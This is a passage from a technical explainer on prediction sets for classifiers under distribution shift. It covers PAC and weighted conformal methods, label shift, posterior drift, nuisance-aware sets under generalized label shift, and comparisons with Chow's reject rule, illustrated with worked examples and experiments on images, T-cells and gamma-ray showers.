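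In *PAC Prediction Sets Under Covariate Shift*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2021) extend this to the target by discarding some calibration examples. They keep each example with probability w(x)/b, where b is the largest weight. In the hospital example b is 3, so they would keep every older patient and one in six younger ones. From 800 younger and 200 older patients, this leaves about 133 younger and 200 older, which is the clinic's mix of 40% and 60%. Ordinary PAC calibration then applies to the remaining third.

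When the weights are uncertain, the method uses an interval for each one and chooses the threshold for the worst case, in which calibration examples whose true label the set misses get the highest weights in their intervals and the rest get the lowest. To get the intervals, Park and colleagues sort inputs into ten bins and compare how many source and target inputs fall in each. This requires the densities to vary little within a bin. They set the permitted variation by hand and leave a rigorous choice to future work.

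One set of tests used images of 345 kinds of object in six styles, with all six styles as the source and one as the target. Another used photographs from 1,000 classes with artificial corruptions. The error limit was 10% and δ was 0.001%. The table gives averages over 100 trials, with the average number of labels in brackets.

| Target | No correction | Weighted conformal, estimated ratio | Park and colleagues |
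|---|---|---|---|
| Quick drawings | 6.9% (5.9) | 9.7% (3.8) | 6.7% (6.1) |
| Sketches | 14.2% (13.1) | 11.6% (18.6) | 7.8% (40.3) |
| Infographics | 36.3% (36.4) | 11.4% (165.1) | 7.8% (216.4) |
| Corrupted photographs | 12.7% (9.3) | 11.1% (67.0) | 6.1% (35.8) |

Weighted conformal prediction removed most of the excess error, but its average error still exceeded 10% on three of these targets. The estimated ratio is the likely cause, since these are averages over many calibration sets. The PAC method's error stayed below the limit throughout, but its sets were usually much larger. On infographics, where the best single guess was wrong 71% of the time, it returned more than half of the labels. A binary classifier in the same position would return {0,1} most of the time.

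*Prediction Sets Adaptive to Unknown Covariate Shift* (Qiu, Dobriban and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2022) proves that PAC prediction sets are uninformative if the covariate shift is completely unknown. Park and colleagues avoid this result by assuming that their intervals for the importance weights contain the true values with high probability.

### PAC sets under label shift

Weights are easier to bound under label shift, because there is only one per class. Si, Park and colleagues (2023), in *PAC Prediction Sets Under Label Shift*, compute confidence intervals for the shares that enter the frequency estimate, then use the equations to turn these into bounds on the weights. In the earlier two-class example, suppose t lies between 76% and 84%, f between 9% and 11%, and s between 37% and 39%. The frequency of class 1 then lies between 26/73 and 30/67, or about 36% to 45%. If class 1 made up 5% of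 the source, its weight is between 7.1 and 9.0. The method then discards examples and allows for the worst case as before.

One of the five datasets Si and colleagues used is binary and concerns the risk of heart attack. The two classes made up 94% and 6% of the source and, in the larger shift, 63.6% and 36.4% of the target. With 42,000 labelled source examples, 42,000 unlabelled target inputs, an error limit of 10% and δ = 0.05%, their method met the guarantee, but methods that ignored the shift or treated the estimated weights as exact did not. A cruder method, which divides the error limit by the largest plausible weight, also met the guarantee but gave larger sets, because the rare class has a weight of about 6 and the method therefore allows an error of only about 1.6% on the source.

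They also compared their method with a PAC version of class-specific thresholds, which gave larger sets. However, the class frequencies in this test shifted only slightly, to 91.3% and 8.7%, and the error limit was still 10%. A rule that always predicts the common class meets the 10% limit with an error rate of 8.7%, although it misclassifies every member of the rare class. Smaller sets are therefore weak evidence for a method in this setting. In the conference version, Si, Park and colleagues (2024) choose error limits that make the average set size greater than one, so that a classifier forced to give a single label should not be able to meet them.

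### Avoiding the density ratio in high dimensions

Density ratios are hard to estimate for images and other inputs with many variables. *Likelihood-Ratio Regularized Quantile Regression* (Joshi, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) avoids estimating the ratio as a whole. It replaces the single threshold with a function h(x) and includes label y when its score s(x, y) is at most h(x).

To fit h, they start from the pinball loss. If S is the score of the true label, the loss is (1 − α)(S − h) when S is above h and α(h − S) when it is below. A constant h that minimises the average loss is the usual 1 − α quantile. For a more flexible h, the minimum has a useful property. If h can move slightly in the direction of some function g without leaving the permitted family, then at the minimum

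E_source[g(X) · (1{S ≤ h(X)} − (1 − α))] = 0,

where 1{S ≤ h(X)} is 1 if the set contains the true label and 0 otherwise. Averaging over the source with weight w(X) is the same as averaging over the target, so setting g = w gives target coverage of exactly 1 − α. This requires a family flexible enough to include the direction w, and a very flexible family can overfit.

Joshi and colleagues therefore add a penalty that pulls a multiple of h towards w:

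E_source[(βh(X) − w(X))²] = β²·E_source[h(X)²] − 2β·E_target[h(X)] + a constant.

The constant doesn't depend on h or β, so the method can ignore it. The other two terms are plain averages over source inputs and target inputs, and neither contains w. The method minimises the pinball loss plus λ times these two terms over both h and β. If the family is linear and contains w, setting both derivatives to zero gives

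target coverage = 1 − α + 2λβ · E_source[(βh(X) − w(X))²],

which is at least 1 − α when β is positive. With finite data, coverage can fall short by a small amount, which Joshi and colleagues bound.

In reported experiments, the method gives better results than existing methods on crime rates in American communities and on an image classification task. But the user still has to choose a family that contains w or a close approximation to it, such as linear combinations of the features that a pretrained network computes. The method also doesn't help in regions with no source data.

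### Posterior drift

Posterior drift is a change in p(y | x), the probability of each label given the input, while the mix of inputs stays the same. For example, a spam filter's users might change their minds about which newsletters they want. The density ratio is then 1 everywhere, so weighted calibration gives the same result as unweighted calibration, and the drift can't be detected from unlabelled target inputs.

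In the balanced bell-curve example, coverage in each class falls from 95% to about 89% if one input in ten, chosen at random, switches to the opposite class. Of the inputs now in class 0, 90% were there before, and the answer includes label 0 for 95% of them. The other 10% came from class 1, and the answer includes label 0 for only 36% of those. Coverage of class 0 is therefore 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 36%, and by symmetry it is the same for class 1.

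Split calibration on new labelled examples from the target, at least 19 per class for an error level of 5%, restores the class-conditional guarantee. The new probability of label 1 is 0.1 + 0.8·p(1 | x), which ranks the inputs in the same order as before, so the old model is still the best one to use and only its thresholds need to change. With enough examples, the thresholds move from ±0.645 to about ±1.27, and the share of two-label answers rises from 31% to 59%.

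If the drift changes how the inputs rank by class probability, recalibration still restores coverage, but the old model no longer gives the smallest sets. Making them smaller requires retraining on target labels or an assumption about how the old probabilities relate to the new ones.

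## Hidden conditions that change between training and use

Class-specific thresholds maintain coverage under label shift, but they can fail when a hidden condition changes, such as the batch protocol in the T-cell test. Masserano and colleagues developed nuisance-aware prediction sets for this case. Under generalized label shift, these sets have the chosen coverage in each class at every value of the hidden condition ν, whatever the new mix of classes and conditions.

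### Where class-specific thresholds fail

Their synthetic example has a single measurement x between 0 and 1. Class 1 contains the cases of interest, and its density is known:

p(x | 1) = e^x/(e − 1).

The density of class 0 depends on ν, which can lie anywhere between 1 and 10:

p(x | 0, ν) = ν·e^(−νx)/(1 − e^(−ν)).

Class 1 becomes more common as x rises and class 0 becomes less common, gently when ν = 1 and steeply when ν = 10. The classes are hardest to separate at ν = 1, where their densities are mirror images. The paper presents its results for this example as curves, and the numbers below are calculated directly from the two formulas.

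Suppose the two classes are equally common and the source has all values of ν in equal proportion. For α = 5%, the class-specific threshold includes label 0 in the predicted set up to x = 0.671. This covers 95% of class 0 on average, but coverage varies widely with ν.

| ν | Coverage of class 0 with the cut-off at 0.671 | Cut-off that would give 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.3% | 0.918 |
| 2 | 85.4% | 0.861 |
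| 4 | 94.9% | 0.674 |
| 10 | 99.9% | 0.300 |

If ν is 1 throughout the target, coverage of class 0 drops to 77% and marginal coverage to 86%. The size of the drop depends on the values ν takes in the target. Masserano and colleagues simulate a shift to values close to 4, which would lower this threshold's coverage by less than a quarter of a percentage point at α = 5%.

The corrections for label shift and covariate shift don't solve this problem, because a change in ν can alter both p(x | y) and p(y | x). At x = 0.7, for example, the probability of label 1 is 60% if ν = 1 and 99% if ν = 10.

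### From a trained classifier to a prediction set

The basic method has five steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on source examples to estimate p(y | x).
2. Convert its output into a test statistic τ_y(x) for each label, which is low when x is a poor fit for label y.
3. Use separate calibration examples, with recorded y and ν, to estimate how often each cut-off would reject the true label at each value of ν.
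4. For each label, choose a cut-off C_y that rejects the true label at most a fraction α of the time at every ν.
5. For a new input x, return every label with τ_y(x) > C_y.

The test statistic is the same quotient of odds as before:

τ_y(x) = [p(y | x)/p(1 − y | x)] · [p(1 − y)/p(y)].

With nuisance parameters, Bayes' rule turns this into a ratio of averaged densities, known as a Bayes factor:

τ_y(x) = ∫ p(x | y, ν)·p(ν | y) dν / ∫ p(x | 1 − y, ν)·p(ν | 1 − y) dν.

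The averages use the source distribution of ν, so τ_y may not be the most powerful statistic for the target. That can make the prediction sets larger but doesn't affect their coverage, because the method sets the cut-offs separately for whatever statistic it uses.

Step 3 estimates the rejection probability

W(C; y, ν) = P(τ_y(X) ≤ C | Y = y, ν),

which is the chance that the test for label y wrongly rejects an input from class y under condition ν. The same calibration examples also show how often the test correctly rejects inputs from the other class. For each ν, plotting the correct rejections against the false ones gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, the standard graph of a classifier's trade-off between the two.

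With only a few possible values of ν, we could estimate W by counting rejections in each group. A continuous ν may never take the same value twice, so Masserano and colleagues use regression. They compare each calibration example with K cut-offs drawn from the observed values of the statistic, recording 1 if the statistic is at or below the cut-off and 0 otherwise. For instance, a class 0 example with ν = 3 and τ₀ = 1.7 gives the following four rows:

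| y | ν | Cut-off C | Recorded value Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 0 | 3 | 4 | 1 |

The average of Z at a given y, ν and C is W(C; y, ν), so a model that predicts Z from these three quantities estimates W. Raising the cut-off C can never reduce the number of rejected inputs, so the model's predictions must not fall as C rises. Masserano and colleagues enforce this with gradient-boosted decision trees, which combine many small trees.

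If we knew ν, we would choose the cut-off at which W reaches α, written W⁻¹(α; y, ν). Since we don't, step 4 takes the lowest of these cut-offs:

C_y = inf_ν W⁻¹(α; y, ν).

Here "inf" means the minimum, or the limiting value if no minimum exists. Lowering a cut-off makes the test reject less often, so the cut-off for the hardest condition is safe for all the others.

The user fits the classifier and W only once. The fitted function covers all cut-offs, so changing α requires a new search over ν but no retraining.

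### Why coverage survives the shift

As before, let P stand for probabilities on the source and Q for probabilities on the target. Generalized label shift means that q(x | y, ν) = p(x | y, ν). The trained classifier is fixed, so the inputs with τ_y(x) ≤ C form a fixed region. Therefore

Q(τ_y(X) ≤ C | y, ν) = ∫_{τ_y(x) ≤ C} q(x | y, ν) dx
= ∫_{τ_y(x) ≤ C} p(x | y, ν) dx
= W(C; y, ν).

The rejection probability is thus the same on the source and the target. The prediction set leaves out the true label y exactly when τ_y(X) ≤ C_y. By construction, C_y is no higher than W⁻¹(α; y, ν) for any ν, and W never falls as C rises, so

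Q(Y ∈ H(X) | y, ν) = 1 − W(C_y; y, ν)
≥ 1 − W(W⁻¹(α; y, ν); y, ν)
= 1 − α.

The last line assumes that some cut-off gives a rejection probability of exactly α. If ties prevent this, a slightly lower cut-off keeps the error at or below α.

The result holds for each class at every ν, so averaging over any target distribution of y and ν gives marginal coverage of at least 1 − α. This remains true if the relationship between class and condition differs from training, for example if a new hospital uses one protocol for most of its cytotoxic cells and another for most of its CD4+ cells.

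The proof works for any fixed test statistic, so the classifier may be inaccurate or trained on a different population. Only the calibration examples must share the target's distribution of inputs given class and condition.

The same function W can also guarantee a minimum power. The user finds the cut-off that gives the required power for each ν, then uses the highest one. This guarantees at least that power at every ν but no longer limits how often the test rejects the true label.

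### The price of the worst case

In the synthetic example, τ₀ falls as x rises, so the test for label 0 rejects high values of x. Solving

(e^(−νx) − e^(−ν))/(1 − e^(−ν)) = 0.05

for x gives the cut-off at each ν. It is highest at ν = 1, where x = 0.918, so the worst-case rule keeps label 0 up to that point. The density of class 1 doesn't depend on ν, and 5% of the class lies below x = 0.082, so the rule includes label 1 from there upwards. Inputs between 0.082 and 0.918 get both labels.

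Someone who knew that ν = 4 could stop including label 0 at x = 0.674. The table compares the two rules on a target where ν is 4.

| True class and answer | Worst-case rule | Rule with ν = 4 known |
|---|---|---|
| Class 1: {1} | 12.5% | 44.0% |
| Class 1: {0,1} | 82.5% | 51.0% |
| Class 1: {0} | 5% | 5% |
| Class 0: {0} | 28.6% | 28.6% |
| Class 0: {0,1} | 70.7% | 66.4% |
| Class 0: {1} | 0.7% | 5% |

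When ν is unknown, the worst-case rule gives the answer {1} to 12.5% of class 1, compared with 44% when ν is known. But fewer of these answers are wrong. If the classes are equally common, the error rate among {1} answers is 5.5%, compared with 10.2% when ν is known.

The worst-case rule also loses power when nothing shifts. If the target has the same even spread of ν as the source, class-specific thresholds give the answer {1} to 44% of class 1 and have exactly the right coverage. The worst-case rule gives it to only 12.5%, while covering 99.1% of class 0. Masserano and colleagues found that under ordinary label shift, their method covered more than it needed to and had less power than class-specific thresholds for every set of class frequencies they tried. The worst-case rule is therefore a poor choice for a user who has good reason to believe that only the class frequencies will change.

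Empty answers are rare at the usual error levels. In this example, the worst-case rule gives them only if α is above 37.8%.

### Estimating the hidden condition

The worst-case cut-off is needlessly cautious if the user has some evidence about ν, but estimating ν from x and using the cut-off for that estimate can break the guarantee. Suppose we estimate ν by its average given x, assuming class 0 and the source distribution of ν. At x = 0.80 the estimate is 2.76, and the cut-off for that value is just under 0.80, so the rule drops label 0 from about 0.80 upwards. If ν is actually 1, the rule wrongly rejects 13% of class 0 instead of 5%, because the estimate is biased towards values that were common in the source.

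Masserano and colleagues tested a similar shortcut, which puts an estimate of ν into the class probabilities. It had neither marginal nor class-conditional coverage, even without a shift. An earlier framework, *Likelihood-Free Frequentist Inference* (2021), uses estimated nuisance parameters to avoid a difficult search over all their values. According to the paper, such methods do not always control the error rate but are often good approximations.

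A safer approach replaces the single estimate with a confidence set. The user sets aside a small part γ of the error level α and constructs a set S_y(x) that contains the true ν with probability at least 1 − γ, for each class y and every ν. The cut-off then has to allow only for the values in this set, but at the stricter error level α − γ:

C_y(x) = inf_{ν ∈ S_y(x)} W⁻¹(α − γ; y, ν).

To prove coverage, fix the true class y and the true condition ν. A wrong rejection can happen in two ways:

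- The confidence set misses ν. This has probability at most γ.
- The set contains ν, and the test rejects label y. In this case C_y(x) is no higher than W⁻¹(α − γ; y, ν), because the minimum includes the true ν. The input's statistic must therefore be at or below W⁻¹(α − γ; y, ν), which has probability at most α − γ.

Adding the two gives

Q(τ_y(X) ≤ C_y(X) | y, ν) ≤ γ + (α − γ) = α.

The two events need not be independent, so the user may compute the confidence set and the test statistic from the same measurement. Statisticians have divided the error level this way for ordinary hypothesis tests since the 1990s.

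### How much of the error budget to spend

Suppose an instrument measures ν with a normally distributed error of standard deviation 0.25, and it reads 4. With α = 5%, the choice of γ has the following effect:

| γ | Confidence interval for ν | Label 0 included up to | Class 1 answered {1} |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (reading ignored) | 1 to 10 | 0.918 | 12.5% |
| 0.01% | 3.03 to 4.97 | 0.774 | 32.0% |
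| 0.1% | 3.18 to 4.82 | 0.763 | 33.4% |
| 1% | 3.36 to 4.64 | 0.778 | 31.5% |
| 3% | 3.46 to 4.54 | 0.861 | 20.5% |

Even a tiny γ rules out the difficult values near 1 and more than doubles the share of class 1 that gets the answer {1}. A larger γ narrows the interval only slightly more and leaves less of the error budget for the test. In a similar calculation with ν close to 4, Masserano and colleagues found that the best γ was about 0.1%.

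A confidence set doesn't always help. If the instrument reads 1.2 and γ is 1%, the interval contains the worst value, ν = 1. The cut-off then rises to 0.934, and only 10.2% of class 1 gets the answer {1}, compared with 12.5% if the user ignores the reading. The proof holds only if the user fixes γ before seeing which value gives the smaller set.

Without such an instrument, the user can train a second model to infer ν from x. *Trustworthy scientific inference for inverse problems with generative models* (Carzon, Masserano and colleagues, 2025) presents a general method for this, called Frequentist-Bayes (FreB). The method scores each parameter value by a generative model's estimate of its probability given the data, then estimates how that score is distributed at each true value, using the same kind of regression as for W. The confidence region contains every value that the resulting test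 doesn't reject. Because the region covers the parameter itself, each value can have its own cut-off, and the method doesn't need to take a worst case.

In one test of FreB, the task was to infer the energy and direction of simulated gamma rays. The generative model was trained on gamma rays like those from the Crab Nebula, a bright source. Its uncorrected 90% regions contained the true values for 86% of events from that source, but for only 73% of events from a hypothetical dark-matter source, which produces more high-energy rays. FreB raised coverage to about 90% for both. A region like this could serve as the confidence set for ν, though an inaccurate one would take up more of the allowed error than the planned γ.

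A positive γ also requires more computation. The confidence set then changes from input to input, so the method has to search for new cut-offs each time, whereas γ = 0 uses one cut-off per label for all inputs. In the cosmic-ray experiment, a positive γ took about 4 seconds per event on a laptop, compared with 6 seconds in total for γ = 0. The search becomes harder as the number of nuisance parameters grows.

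### When the rejection probability is only an estimate

The proofs assume that W is known, but in practice the user has to estimate it. Coverage is therefore approximate, unlike in split conformal calibration, whose guarantee holds for any sample size. Carzon and colleagues prove that the false rejection rate of their tests approaches α as the calibration set grows, if the regression becomes accurate at every parameter value. They also show that the error in the p-values shrinks at the same rate as the largest error in the regression. Neither result gives a firm bound for a particular calibration set.

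Errors at the worst value of ν matter most. If the regression overestimates the safe cut-off there, the method rejects the true label too often under that condition. A model that smooths over neighbouring values can easily make this mistake when the worst value is at the edge of the range, as ν = 1 is in the example. An error elsewhere can make the final cut-off too low, which makes the prediction sets larger than necessary but does not reduce coverage.

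Masserano and colleagues recommend checking the fit on held-out examples. For each example, the user computes the estimated W at its own statistic, class and condition. If the estimate is correct, these values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so 5% are below 0.05, 10% are below 0.10, and so on. A P–P plot of the observed shares against the expected ones should then be a straight diagonal line.

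This check needs a separate plot for each range of ν, because opposite errors can cancel out. Suppose a single rejection curve is estimated for class 0 in the synthetic example, ignoring ν. Over the whole source, exactly 5% of the values are below 0.05 and the plot looks perfect, but among examples with ν close to 1, about 23% are below 0.05. Each plot also needs plenty of data. The standard error of a 5% share is about 2.2 percentage points with 100 examples and 0.7 with 1,000.

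Carzon and colleagues avoid fixed ranges by checking coverage with a second regression. They record whether the confidence set for each held-out example contains the true value, then fit the regression to predict this result from the parameters. For a binary classifier, the second regression would use y and ν to predict whether the prediction set contains the true label. This would estimate coverage for every class and condition, though the second regression can also be wrong.

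### Calibration in cells

*Conformal Calibration of Statistical Confidence Sets* (Cabezas, Soares and colleagues, 2024) presents TRUST, a method that divides the parameter space into cells instead of fitting a smooth function. TRUST uses a regression tree to group parameter values with similar average test statistics, then applies conformal calibration within each cell. Finding the lowest cut-off over all ν then only requires comparing a finite number of cells, which is much easier when there are many nuisance parameters.

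If the calibration examples are separate from those used to build the tree, average coverage within each cell is at least 1 − α for any sample size. When a condition has a few known values, such as four batch protocols, each combination of class and protocol can be its own cell. Using the lowest cut-off across the protocols gives a finite-sample guarantee for every class and protocol. At α = 5%, each cell needs at least 19 examples, so two classes and four protocols need at least 152.

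When ν is continuous, the guarantee holds only on average over each cell. In the synthetic example, a cell from ν = 1 to ν = 2 with plenty of evenly spread data would have a cut-off of 0.894. Coverage of class 0 would be 95% on average over the cell but 93.5% at ν = 1. Smaller cells reduce this gap but contain fewer examples. Cabezas and colleagues prove that coverage approaches the target at every parameter value as the number of simulations grows, provided the estimated distributions become accurate everywhere.

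They also compute a confidence interval for each cut-off. For a classifier, the interval shows whether a label is clearly in the set, clearly outside it, or impossible to decide with the existing simulations. If many labels are undecided, the user can run more simulations. Masserano and colleagues' method returns the estimated set without measuring the uncertainty in that estimate.

*RECAP* (Tang and Allen, 2026) criticises both approaches. It points out that regression methods depend on accurate estimates, which are hard to get with many parameters. It also notes that a tree built on averages can miss conditions that affect only the spread or the tails. Suppose the test statistic has the same average under two equally common protocols but twice the standard deviation under the second. The tree has no basis for separating them. If the statistic is normally distributed, a shared cut-off with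 an average error of 5% would wrongly reject about 10% of inputs under the second protocol and only 0.4% under the first.

Tang and Allen instead pool simulations whose test statistics have similar distributions, even if their parameter values are far apart. For example, if temperature and humidity affect the statistic only through their sum, the method can calibrate on the sum alone. In their simulations, this gave coverage closer to the target than existing methods did. The advantage depends on knowing or learning the right summary of the parameters. Tang and Allen study confidence sets for parameters in general rather than binary classifiers.

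### Requirements that calibration cannot replace

Nuisance-aware sets also require the user to identify the relevant conditions and record them for the calibration examples. This is easiest with a simulator, where the user sets every parameter, but Masserano and colleagues note that the method also works with ordinary data if the conditions were recorded. If the laboratory records the batch protocol but not sample age, and age also affects the gene counts, a change in age can alter p(x | y, ν), in which case the proof no longer applies.

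The worst-case cut-off of 0.918 is safe for ν between 1 and 10, but if ν were 0.5 in the target, coverage of class 0 would fall to 93.5%. Extending the range to include 0.5 would restore the guarantee, but it would raise the cut-off, produce more two-label answers, and require calibration data for the added values.

The method can be extended beyond two classes, but this takes more work. One approach compares the classes in pairs, which takes 45 comparisons for ten classes. Testing each class against all the others combined takes only ten, but the ROC curves are then no longer stable under a shift, because the inputs outside class y come from several classes whose mix can change with the target and with ν. By the argument above, the probability of rejecting y when it is the true label is still the same on the source and the target, so coverage can still hold. However, the user can no longer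 predict from the source the power to exclude y when another label is true.

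## Comparison with conformal sets and forced labels

In the example of two equally common bell curves, the best forced classifier gives label 0 below zero and label 1 above it, and is wrong on 15.9% of inputs. At α = 5%, the set-valued classifier gives the same label on 69% of inputs and both labels on the other 31%.

### Coverage and accuracy

| Set-valued answer | Share of inputs | Error rate of the forced label |
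|---|---|---|
| One label | 68.9% | 7.3% |
| Both labels | 31.1% | 34.9% |
| All inputs | 100% | 15.9% |

The set-valued classifier has no more information than the forced one, but it has a lower error rate on its single-label answers because it returns both labels where a guess would be wrong 35% of the time.

A user might expect 95% coverage to mean that 95% of the single-label answers are right, but here the figure is 92.7%. Two-label answers always contain the true label, so all the errors fall on the single-label answers. If no answers are empty,

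error rate among single-label answers = P(Y ∉ H(X)) / P(single-label answer).

At a given coverage, single-label answers are less reliable when there are fewer of them. For example, if the bell curves were centred at −0.3 and 0.3, only 20% of inputs would get a single label at α = 5%, and a quarter of those labels would be wrong.

### Chow's rule

A classifier can also decide when to abstain by assigning a loss to abstention. In 1970, C. K. Chow derived the rule that minimizes expected loss. A wrong label has a loss of 1, a right label has a loss of 0, and rejecting the input (declining to name a label) has a loss of ρ. If the likelier label has probability p, naming it has an expected loss of 1 − p, so the classifier should reject the input when 1 − p is greater than ρ. With two labels, 1 − p is at most 0.5, so the classifier never rejects when ρ is above 0.5.

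Rejecting an input in a two-class problem means answering {0,1}. If ρ is below 0.5, Chow's rule gives the same answers as a set-valued classifier with a single probability threshold of ρ. In the balanced example, the threshold for 95% coverage is 0.216, so choosing α = 5% implicitly treats an abstention as about a fifth as bad as an error. If asking an expert is only a tenth as bad as an error, the classifier should abstain on 52% of inputs, which leaves 1.8% of all inputs with a wrong label.

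With more than two labels, a set-valued classifier differs from a classifier with a reject option, because a rejection doesn't show which labels are still plausible. Sadinle and colleagues compared the two at equal total coverage, counting a rejection as a set of all the labels. When they sorted abalones into three age groups with 90% coverage, the reject option gave an average of 2.02 labels and the set-valued classifier gave 1.78. For handwritten digits, the averages were 2.09 and 1.27.

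Even with two labels, Chow's rule doesn't protect a rare class. Suppose class 0 makes up 95% of the population and ρ is still 0.216. The rule then rejects only 5.3% of inputs and assigns {0} to 43% of class 1. Kalan and colleagues point out that such cost-based methods balance overall error against abstention in one objective, without a separate limit for each class.

Penalizing the two types of error unequally can help the rare class. If the penalty is c₁ for missing a true 1 and c₀ for missing a true 0, the best forced classifier predicts label 1 when its probability is above c₀/(c₀ + c₁). Making each penalty inversely proportional to the frequency of its class gives a threshold of 5% in this population. This moves the cut-off on x back to zero, and the classifier misses 15.9% of each class. However, the user has to know the class frequencies and update the penalties if the frequencies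 change.

### Limiting errors among single-label answers

Some users care most about how often a definite answer is wrong. According to Sadinle and colleagues, Christophe Denis and Mohamed Hebiri's 2015 method for two classes controls coverage among inputs that get a single label, and so controls this error rate. Kalan and colleagues describe two general ways to pose the problem. The user can limit the error rate among answered inputs and answer as many as possible, or limit the share of unanswered inputs and minimise the error rate among the rest.

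With 95% of inputs in class 0, the forced classifier meets a 5% limit on overall error without abstaining, even though it misclassifies 68% of class 1. Setting a separate limit for each class, as Rava and Gang's method does, prevents this. Per-class limits also hold under label shift, because the distribution of answers within each class stays the same.

*Selective prediction-set models with coverage rate guarantees* combines abstention with prediction sets. For each input, its models either return a set or abstain, and the user chooses the penalty for abstaining. Coverage counts only the inputs the models accept, so a user who needs a guarantee for every patient can't rely on it alone. Training also penalises acceptance equally across the input space, which encourages the models to abstain on unfamiliar inputs.

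The table matches some common needs to guarantees, using a medical test in which class 1 is the disease.

| What the user wants to control | Suitable method | Unaffected by a change in class frequencies? |
|---|---|---|
| Share of sick patients whom the test wrongly clears | Class-conditional coverage | Yes |
| Error rate among sick patients with a definite answer | Limit on single-label errors in each class | Yes |
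| Share of {1} answers that are wrong | Limit on errors among {1} answers | No |
| Total cost of errors and expert reviews | Chow's rule | No |
| Number of cases that experts must review | Limit on the share of unanswered inputs | No |

### Forced labels when a hidden condition changes

The Bayes classifier is the best forced classifier for a given population. Under label shift, the user can correct its probabilities with the new class frequencies. This correction doesn't change how the probabilities rank the inputs, so a new threshold on the old probabilities is enough. Masserano and colleagues note that this doesn't work under generalized label shift, because the old and new probabilities may rank the inputs differently.

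For example, suppose that under batch protocol A, 60% of cytotoxic cells and 20% of CD4+ cells give reading *a*, while 20% of cytotoxic cells and 60% of CD4+ cells give reading *b*. Protocol B swaps the two readings. If the two cell types are equally common and the source uses protocol A for 80% of cells, the probability that a cell is cytotoxic is 65% at *a* and 35% at *b*. If the target uses protocol B for 80% of cells, the probabilities become 35% at *a* and 65% at *b*. To correct for this change, the user would have to know the new mix of protocols, which is hidden.

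The forced classifier can also fail when the order stays the same. In the synthetic example with ν between 1 and 10, the best forced classifier for the source switches to label 1 at about x = 0.34. It mislabels 20% of class 0 on the source, but 54% if ν is 1 throughout the target. At ν = 1, the nuisance-aware classifier with α = 5% returns {1} for only 5% of class 0, but it returns both labels for 82.5%, so it mostly replaces wrong answers with abstentions.

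### Cell types under four protocols

Masserano and colleagues compared nuisance-aware sets with three other kinds of prediction set in the T-cell test. They generated 80,000 cells with scDesign3, a simulator that fits a statistical model to real gene counts. Two of the four batch protocols came from real experiments on blood cells. They created the other two by resampling the protocol's effects on individual genes, one from the weaker half of the real effects and the other from the stronger half.

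They trained a classifier on 48,000 cells from all four protocols and used 28,000 cells for calibration and 4,000 for testing. They hid the protocol of each test cell. The three alternatives were sets with a single threshold, sets with one threshold per class, and APS, the adaptive conformal method that adds up label probabilities. All the methods started from the same trained classifier.

The nuisance-aware sets reached the chosen coverage under every protocol, while each alternative fell short under at least two. If the protocols were equally common, each had about 1,000 test cells, so a coverage estimate near 95% has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points. Small shortfalls could therefore be due to chance.

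The shortfalls don't contradict the guarantees of the three alternatives, which promise coverage only on average over the source's mix of protocols.

At the highest confidence levels, APS returned both labels for every test cell. As explained earlier, APS does this with two labels if it omits its random fraction and the error level is below the forced classifier's error rate. The result is therefore probably due to that version of APS and doesn't show that conformal sets in general become uninformative. The nuisance-aware sets kept high power. Precision, the share of single-label answers that are correct, was very high for all the methods at most levels, perhaps because the two cell types were easy to tell apart.

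### A stronger conformal baseline

Unlike the three alternatives, the nuisance-aware method uses the recorded protocols to set its thresholds. A fairer baseline would set a conformal threshold for each combination of cell type and protocol, then keep the most lenient one for each cell type. This calibration in cells, described earlier, guarantees coverage under every protocol for any sample size, whereas the nuisance-aware method relies on an accurate regression.

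There were enough data to set a separate threshold for each of the eight combinations of label and protocol. If the combinations were equally common, each had 3,500 calibration cells, and each threshold's coverage would typically be within 0.4 percentage points of 95%. Masserano and colleagues don't include this baseline. It would use the same worst-case rule as their method and could use the same test statistic, so the two should give almost the same sets. The experiment is good evidence for setting thresholds separately by protocol and keeping the most lenient one, but it doesn't show that the regression is needed when there are only four protocols.

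The regression matters more for a continuous condition such as the energy of a cosmic ray, where conformal calibration guarantees coverage only on average within each range of energies.

### Gamma rays and hadrons by energy

For their second experiment, Masserano and colleagues simulated 99,850 of the particle showers that gamma rays and hadrons produce when they hit the atmosphere. They used 45% of the showers for training, 45% for calibration and 10% for testing. The classifier received counts of four types of particle at each of 36 detectors in a grid, and two angles that give the direction of the incoming ray.

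Energy affects the measurements and, in the training data, is related to the class. The simulated energies range from 100 to 10,000 teraelectronvolts (TeV), with density proportional to 1/E for gamma rays and 1/E² for hadrons. Half of the gamma rays but only 9% of the hadrons are therefore above 1,000 TeV. With equal numbers of each, about 85% of the showers above 1,000 TeV come from gamma rays. A classifier can learn to associate signs of high energy with gamma rays, even though typical gamma-ray sources produce relatively fewer high-energy rays than the simulation.

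The paper divides the test showers at the median energy and compares the nuisance-aware sets with the Bayes classifier. The results appear as curves over a range of confidence levels:

- **Precision:** The basic version, with γ = 0, had high precision, meaning that most showers it labelled as gamma rays really were. In the lower-energy half, its precision was slightly below the Bayes classifier's at low confidence levels. The version that estimates the hidden parameters, with γ set to 30% of α, was more precise than the Bayes classifier at every confidence level in both halves.
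- **True positives:** The nuisance-aware sets identified more gamma rays correctly than the Bayes classifier and mistook fewer for hadrons. The main text credits this to the version with γ = 0, but the caption of the figure credits the version with γ > 0.
- **Two-label answers:** The nuisance-aware sets gave both labels to showers that were hard to classify. The Bayes classifier had to name a class for every shower.

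Abstaining on hard showers would raise precision by itself, as in the bell-curve example. Comparing the method with Chow's rule at the same abstention rate would separate this effect from any advantage of the nuisance-aware thresholds.

The larger number of true positives may also come from a different balance between false positives and false negatives. A forced classifier can find more gamma rays by lowering its threshold, but it then mislabels more hadrons.

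The test showers followed the same distribution as the calibration showers, so this experiment measures performance without a shift. The theory implies that coverage would hold under a change in energies if the estimated rejection probabilities are accurate, but precision would fall with the change in class frequencies. Suppose the classifier gives the single label "gamma ray" to 80% of gamma rays and 5% of hadrons. In the simulated data, which has equal numbers of each, 94% of these labels are correct. With 1,000 hadrons for every gamma ray, only 1.6% are correct. To reach 50% precision, the classifier could mislabel at most 0.08% of hadrons.

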